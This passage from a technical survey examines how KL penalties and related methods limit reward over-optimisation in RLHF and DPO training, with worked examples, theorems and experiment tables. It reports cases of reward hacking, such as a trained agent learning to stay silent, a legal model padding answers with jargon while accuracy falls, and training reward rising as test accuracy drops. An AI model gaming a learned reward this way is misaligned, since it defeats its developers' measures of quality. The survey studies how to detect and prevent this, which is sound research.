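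This is reasonable evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although it measures the tail of the reward, not of the error. The two would differ only if heavy-tailed errors and heavy-tailed true rewards cancelled out, which seems unlikely. More seriously, 16,000 samples contain no information about responses much rarer than one in 16,000, and the construction relies on far rarer ones. The search partly addressed this limitation, but another search method might find higher scores.

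Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a *Rényi divergence*, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and puts more weight on large probability ratios as its order rises. At order 2 it equals the logarithm of Σ π²/π_ref. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table it is 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4, so it grows as the threshold rises, while KL shrinks. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), even with θ below 1. In its experiments with artificial heavy tails and attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the learned and true rewards closer together than KL did.

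### Light-tailed errors and the independence assumption

When the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. If true reward has no upper limit, the KL-optimal policy's true reward rises without limit as β falls. There is a short way to see why. The KL-optimal policy weights each response by exp((r + e)/β), which is exp(r/β) times exp(e/β). Under independence, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of r. The expected true reward at a given β is therefore exactly what a perfect reward model would have given, and the errors only increase the KL divergence. (Z must be finite for this to work at small β, which requires tails somewhat thinner than exponential.)

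For example, suppose the true reward r and the error e are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the learned reward can rise by √(2 × 8 × 2) ≈ 5.7. Half of this rise is true reward and half is error, so each increases by about 2.8. In the worst case, the error would increase by 4.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough to assume instead that the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold, their average true reward peaks at about 0.74 when the threshold is near 1, falls to about 0.32 when it is near 4, and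 then rises slowly towards 1. At high thresholds, nearly all the selected responses have true rewards between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, because responses good enough to pass without an error are rarer. The paper gives the limit of the average as 0, but it is 1 because the selected responses concentrate near the upper end of that range as the threshold rises.

This could easily happen with real annotators and reward models. A reward model may score plain answers accurately but make large errors about long, confident or unusual ones. To test for it, a developer can draw many responses per prompt from π_ref, have annotators judge them more carefully than in the training data, and plot true quality against learned score. Under independence with normal rewards and errors, the plot is a straight line with slope

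variance of r / (variance of r + variance of e).

A curve that flattens or bends down at high scores contradicts this. The sample must include many examples with the highest scores, because training will move the policy toward them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* doesn't run such a test, but it says that independence seems to fail in practice, because other researchers have observed true reward falling. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies these failures by severity without assuming independence.

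### Chi-squared penalties for fixed data

With a fixed dataset, nobody collects new labels for the responses that the new policy favours. As the analysis of reward shift showed, the reward model's error under a new policy π can be its error under π_ref times a multiplier of up to

√(Σ π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x)).

The sum equals one plus the *chi-squared divergence*, the average under π_ref of (π/π_ref − 1)². *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes penalising chi-squared divergence, because it measures how far accuracy on the data carries over to the new policy. KL divergence can measure this poorly. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a multiplier of 10. Raising it to one half gives 6.2 nats and a multiplier of 500.

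χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). This corresponds to penalising both chi-squared and KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, instead of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 11 instead of 22,000.

A small example shows how the KL-optimal and χPO policies can differ. The reference policy gives a safe answer, with true reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare answer has true reward 1, and the other has 0, as do all remaining responses. The data may well contain neither rare answer, so the fitted reward may swap their values. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-optimal policy for this wrong reward gives the zero-reward rare answer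 96% of the time. The χPO policy gives it about 0.5% of the time and otherwise almost always gives the safe answer.

The KL penalty works better here with a larger β. At β = 0.145, it loses only 0.03 relative to always giving the safe answer, although χPO loses only about 0.003 at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every β. They also prove that χPO's loss relative to any chosen policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, which is a weaker requirement than DPO's.

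The experiment compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is well within the standard errors. The benefit appears when the penalty is weak or training runs too long, and it is useful to a developer who can't often measure true quality.

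There are several arguments in defence of KL. Zhao and colleagues showed that a KL penalty combined with pessimistic reward estimates also needs coverage of only the optimal policy, so the weakness comes from using KL with an ordinary reward estimate. The cap on probability ratios also prevents large improvements. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, multiplying that by 11 leaves it very rare. The guarantee for χPO contains a factor of e^(2R), which is 55 for R = 2 and about 3,000 for R = 4, and the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. The guarantee also assumes that a reward function generates the preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that without that assumption, covering only the best policy isn't enough for any method.

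### Closeness to an imitator

The reference policy π_ref, treated so far as a safe starting point, is itself a model trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay close to such a model and still do things those people would avoid.

They first observe that the direction of KL divergence matters. Imitation training keeps KL(demonstrators ‖ π_ref) small by making π_ref give reasonable probability to whatever the demonstrators do. The penalty keeps KL(π ‖ π_ref) small. Neither limits KL(π ‖ demonstrators). If the demonstrators never do something that π_ref does one time in a thousand, a policy identical to π_ref has zero penalty but infinite KL(π ‖ demonstrators).

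The main theorem concerns how an ideal Bayesian imitator behaves in unfamiliar situations. The imitator spreads its belief over all computable hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then follow a simple rule that maximises the reward. Past data can't count against it, because the event has never happened. If this hypothesis needs Δ more bits than the ordinary one, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight. A policy can therefore switch to the rule after the event and add a total of only roughly Δ log 2 nats of KL divergence, however long it continues. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. In the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, the reference policy is a prior, and here that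 prior gives weight to exactly the behaviour that a faulty reward favours.

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the reference policy. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. They capped the KL divergence for the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns. After that, the reference policy was also likely to stay silent, so further silence added almost none. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and in 85% with the 10-nat agent.

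Lengthening the conversation under the same total KL budget didn't make empty replies rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence of an episode rather than the average per token, which falls as the text gets longer even if the behaviour is no better.

The theorem and the experiment support different parts of the argument. The ideal imitator in the theorem is uncomputable, and a real network may treat strange hypotheses quite differently. The experiment used a crude reward, and the researchers discarded one of seven agents because it had learned too little. Silence was simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so the experiment doesn't test that step of the proof, as the researchers acknowledge. It does show that a language model can continue an odd pattern with little KL penalty once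 the pattern has started.

One proposed remedy is an imitator that keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If the true model is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do, so a KL budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrators. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so the remedy is untested. Meanwhile, a developer can test the reference policy in unusual situations and look for unwanted patterns that it readily continues once they begin.

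### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes with KL. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the annotators, so its score was the true reward by definition. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. True reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With d = √KL, the gains fitted

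d(a − b d) for picking the best of N, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the decline is slower, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to about 6 nats, correctly predicted results up to 10 nats.

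True reward at first rises in proportion to √KL, which agrees with the bound for light tails. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not produce the later fall, as Gao and colleagues point out, because true reward would keep rising with the learned reward. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality, though they can't exclude heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

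Gao and colleagues also found that varying the KL penalty's weight changed where training stopped but not the true reward at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. With DPO-type methods, win rates also rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, although these methods train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, and that correcting for length didn't remove the decline.

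The newest measurements of how large the budget should be for a given amount of data come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest true gain that any amount of optimisation achieved. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, this peak was almost linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992). A line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while lines in √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted poorly. The pattern held with noisy labels and when they reweighted responses to match the KL-optimal policy.

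Their theory explains the shape. If true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation s, M comparisons say something about at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws is about s√(2 log m) above average. The true gain is therefore at most about

s × √(2 × min{K, log(pM)}),

where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. A KL budget much above log(pM) buys nothing, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

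This is useful as a rule of thumb, but the experiment doesn't confirm the mechanism. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, but the trained reward models had to generalise to new prompts. The theory's ideal reward model also gives the correct average for each response, so extra optimisation leads to a plateau rather than a fall. For the more dangerous case, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed and faulty objective with enough competence leads to catastrophe, while limiting competence by the right amount gives good outcomes.

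Harm can also appear when the KL divergence looks tiny. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO scored higher on its learned reward while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

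If 0.007 nats were the total divergence for a whole answer, the probability of a correct answer could have changed by at most √(0.007/2), or about 6 percentage points. The test was small, so chance may explain part of the 17-point drop. But GRPO logs usually give an average per token. If 0.007 is a per-token average, a 300-token answer has a total divergence of about 2 nats, which is more than enough to allow a 17-point drop.

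## Whether training reaches the policy the objective defines

Most of the guarantees so far assume that training finds the policy that maximises the objective. But even with an accurate reward, training can stall before reaching it or converge to a different one.

Most algorithms follow a *policy gradient*. They sample responses from the current policy and change the parameters to make responses with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. Each response contributes to the update in proportion to its probability, so a response that the policy rarely produces has little effect.

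For the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable score for each response, the push on the score of y is

π(y|x) × [r(x,y) − average reward].

In the three-response example, the reference policy's average reward is 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the push on a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and that average, which gives 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for A and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B. The pushes are equal because A's reward is further above the average but B is three times as common. If B's reward were 1.9, the push on B would be nearly three times the push on A, even though A would still have the higher reward. With a KL penalty, r − β log(π/π_ref) replaces r in the calculation.

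### How the best response can disappear

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this imbalance can push the probability of the best response close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. They study REINFORCE, the basic method that PPO and GRPO build on. They measure coverage by averaging 1/(probability of an optimal response) over prompts, so lower numbers are better. For one prompt, this is the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal response, which is 10 for the reference policy in the running example.

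Their proof uses a single prompt and a small number ε, which can be anything up to 1/64.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The starting coverage is 6, so 30 draws from the starting model would include the best response 99.6% of the time. At ε = 0.001, the first push is 0.084 on the best response and 0.166 on the second best. At first, both gain probability from the worthless responses, and the average reward rises. But the second-best response gains faster and eventually takes probability from the best one too. Once the worthless responses have almost no probability left, the average reward is about 0.997. The push on the best response is then its tiny probability times about 0.003, so training stalls.

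For REINFORCE to get within ε of the highest reward and stay there, coverage must first worsen to at least e^(1/(4√ε))/7. REINFORCE needs at least e^(1/(4√ε))/(630α√ε) steps, where α is the learning rate. The table uses α = 0.2, the largest value the theorem permits.

| ε | Coverage worsens to at least | Steps needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 (no use, since it starts at 6) | 1 |
| 0.001 | 390 | 680 |
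| 0.0001 | 10 billion | 57 billion |

The exponential growth matters only when the target is very precise, and the stalled policy's reward is only about 3ε below the best. A simulation by Huang and colleagues is more relevant to ordinary training. They lowered the second-best reward to 0.8 and the best response's starting probability to 1/16, and included 100 worthless responses. With a weak penalty, REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

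The problem comes from the shape of the objective, so sampling more responses per step would not remove it. The theorem already assumes exact gradients, which unlimited samples would provide, and each response has its own score, which rules out interference between responses. A known inequality bounds the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward by a constant times the size of the gradient times the largest value of π*/π, where π* here is an optimal policy. A tiny gradient therefore shows that the policy's reward is close to the best only if the policy still produces the best response reasonably often.

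A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse either. For the optimum to be within ε of the best reward in this example, β can be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 0.002 at ε = 0.001. With β that small, if the best response has become 100 times rarer, the penalty adds only 0.01 to its effective reward, and the update multiplies that addition by the response's tiny probability. A stronger penalty would act sooner, but its optimum would be too close to the starting model to come within ε of the best reward.

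Strong penalties make training easier. Huang and colleagues also bound how many steps training with exact gradients needs to approach the KL-optimal policy. For the running example, their bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 on the KL-regularised objective after about 4,400 steps at β = 1, but only after 20 trillion steps at β = 0.1. Both figures are upper limits, so training may be much faster.

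### Resetting the reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to keep the penalty strong but move its reference. Each round trains the policy with a penalty for leaving the latest reference, and the result becomes the reference for the next round. If every round were exact, the policy after t rounds would be

π_t(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(t r(x,y)/β) / Z_t(x),

where π_ref is the original reference and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. As in the earlier example of two rounds, this is the KL-optimal policy for the original reference with a weaker penalty, here β/t. Its expected reward is within β log C / t of the best possible, where C is the original model's coverage.

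In practice, each round is inexact, and the errors accumulate. The main theorem requires each of T rounds to end within 1/(64CT² log(eT)) nats of its exact target, averaged over prompts. The final policy's expected reward is then within β log(2C)/T of the best. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces optimal responses at least half as often as the original model did.

The condition is hard to meet. With C = 10 and β = 1, coming within 0.1 of the best reward takes 30 rounds, each solved to within 0.0000004 nats. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps between batches of new samples. Huang and colleagues suggest solving each round more thoroughly.

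They also prove that versions of PPO and GRPO can meet the condition with steps and samples growing in proportion to C/ε³, up to logarithmic and other problem-dependent factors. This result covers policies built on fixed features, with a reward linear in the same features, and treats each response as a single unit rather than a sequence of tokens. With constants left out, 1/ε³ is smaller than the lower limit for REINFORCE only when ε is below about 0.0001. The simulation shows a more practical gain. With a strong penalty, the average reward reached 0.99 after 520 steps when resetting every ten steps, compared with 2,911 when resetting every 100.

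A round can use regression instead of a policy gradient. One method draws two responses from the latest policy, π_t, and fits the difference in β log(π/π_t) to the difference in reward. Z cancels, as in DPO. With fixed features this loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Huang and colleagues argue that online DPO remains prone to collapse because it keeps the original reference. This is plausible, but their theorem covers only the policy gradient.

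### What "close to the reference" means after a reset

Resets change what the logged KL divergence measures. The table shows exact rounds at β = 1 in the running example.

| Round | Equivalent β for the original reference | Probability of A | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.343 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.015 | 2.18 |
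| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.30 |

By the tenth round the penalty is almost zero, although the policy has moved nearly as far from the original as it can without changing its most likely response. The maximum factor by which a response's probability can increase also grows, from e^(R/β) to e^(tR/β) after t rounds, where R is the range of rewards.

Resets help training reach a high learned reward, whether or not that reward is accurate. The limits on over-optimisation described earlier depend on distance from the original policy, so a developer who resets should keep a frozen copy of that policy and measure KL divergence from it. With resets, the effective strength of the penalty also depends on the number of rounds.

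### Accurate reward models that slow training down

Training is also slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses that the policy usually produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance of the learned reward over the starting policy's responses, averaged over training prompts. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises it tenfold. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

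An accurate reward model can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model scores A, B and C at 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and another scores them at 2, 0 and 0. The first ranks every pair correctly, while the second gives B and C the same score. Yet without a penalty, the first small policy-gradient step raises the true reward 40 times as much with the second model.

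Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version for policies with a separate score for each response. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while an inaccurate one makes training fast despite ranking at most a fraction 2/n of the pairs correctly, where n is the number of responses. The inaccurate model succeeds because it scores one good response far above all the others.

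Multiplying the scores by 100 would fix the three-response example if the gradients were exact. With sampled gradients, it also multiplies the noise. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results. Rescaling also changes the optimum unless the developer adjusts β to match.

The main experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models and used an existing reward model in place of the true reward. Most of the several reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the starting policy. One used the true reward with its scores moved closer together. All had the same overall scale.

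| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. The gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that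 accuracy is generally harmful.

Reward model accuracy matters more in longer runs. With learned rewards, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence, which helps when training is limited by a KL budget rather than by time.

A second set of experiments used public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train policies with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and those gains didn't carry over to true reward.

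A single accuracy score on a public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward model for policy-gradient training. A developer should sample several responses per prompt from the policy to be trained, then measure both the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on those responses. Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

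### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

Even with good coverage and a well-spread reward, the code may optimise a different objective. Algorithms estimate the KL divergence from samples, and three estimates are common:

- K1 = log(π/π_ref)
- K2 = ½ [log(π/π_ref)]²
- K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

K1 and K3 have the right average value, and K3 usually varies less. But the right average doesn't ensure the right gradient, as we saw earlier with GRPO's penalty. Tang and Munos (2025) explain why in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimate for each response and how often each response appears. When the code adds the estimate to the training loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in value.

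For K1, the average gradient under π is the average of ∇log π. This equals Σ∇π, which is zero because probabilities sum to one, so the penalty contributes only noise. For K3, the average gradient is −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of forward KL. K2 gives the right gradient on average, even though its average value is wrong.

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number during differentiation. This works for K1 but not for K3. The table shows the average gradient in each case and the policy it favours in the running example at β = 1.

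| Estimate | Where the code uses it | The penalty's average gradient | Favoured probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Reverse KL, as intended | 0.343, 0.379, 0.279 |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | 1, 0, 0 |
| K2 | Loss | Reverse KL, as intended | 0.343, 0.379, 0.279 |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL | 0.480, 0.248, 0.272 |
| K3 | Reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | None, as the objective has no maximum |

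The last row shows the most dangerous case. If C's probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.06, its K3 value is 6.7, so the penalty lowers C's reward and makes C even less likely.

For sequences, many implementations compute a separate penalty gradient for each token, which ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos correct this by weighting each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. They also point out that the gradient of a token-level K3 loss doesn't match that of any standard divergence between whole responses, so the forward-KL result in the table is exact only for single choices.

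*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at four values of β. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, was stable but did worse than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average accuracy with K1 in the reward was 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

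These results are a good reason to use K1 in the reward by default, but they don't show how well it protects against a faulty learned reward. A program checked the answers, so the reward was accurate, and smaller values of β gave better results. Part of the advantage may also come from comparing forward and reverse KL at the same β, which is unfair for the reason given earlier.

Shah and colleagues also tested *asynchronous* training, in which slightly outdated copies of the policy generate the responses. None of the four combinations has the correct gradient in this setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

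The running example can test the code. A developer can give a three-response policy the rewards 2, 1 and 0, set β = 1 and train until the probabilities settle. A's probability should end near 0.34. If it ends near 0.48, the penalty is forward KL, and if it ends near 1, the penalty isn't working.

### What to monitor during a run

A rising training reward is weak evidence of progress. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, rewarding it only for correct answers. Training reward kept rising while accuracy on a separate test fell. They returned to the best checkpoint, made it the reference and continued training with a KL penalty. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 prevented it but also stopped improvement.

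Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL divergence in these runs but had much less effect on the forward KL. The policy's responses remained plausible under the reference, but it stopped producing many of the reference's other responses. A developer who logs only the penalty would miss this. *ARMOR* prevented the decline by adding a correct response from the reference to each group of training samples.

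These results suggest several measurements to take at regular intervals:

1. The quality of fresh responses to held-out prompts, judged by people or by a reward model that training doesn't use.
2. KL divergence from the original policy in both directions, added up over whole responses. To estimate the forward direction, sample from the original policy and average log(π_ref/π).
3. The probability of known good responses, such as the best of many draws from the original model. If it falls steadily while reward rises, coverage may be collapsing. Individual wordings can become rarer harmlessly, so it also helps to check whether best-of-N from the original model still beats the trained policy.
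4. The spread of learned rewards among responses to the same prompt. Prompts with almost no spread contribute little to training.

When reward stops rising, a developer can test whether training has reached the optimum or stalled by checking the earlier condition for the optimum, that r − β log(π/π_ref) is equal for all responses to a prompt. For the policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at β = 1, this quantity is 0.61 for A, 0.71 for B and 1.10 for C, so the policy isn't optimal and gives C too little probability.

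The same check works on real responses, since it needs only their rewards and their probabilities under the two policies. It should include responses from the original model, because after a coverage collapse, samples from the trained policy alone would lack the best response and so look consistent.
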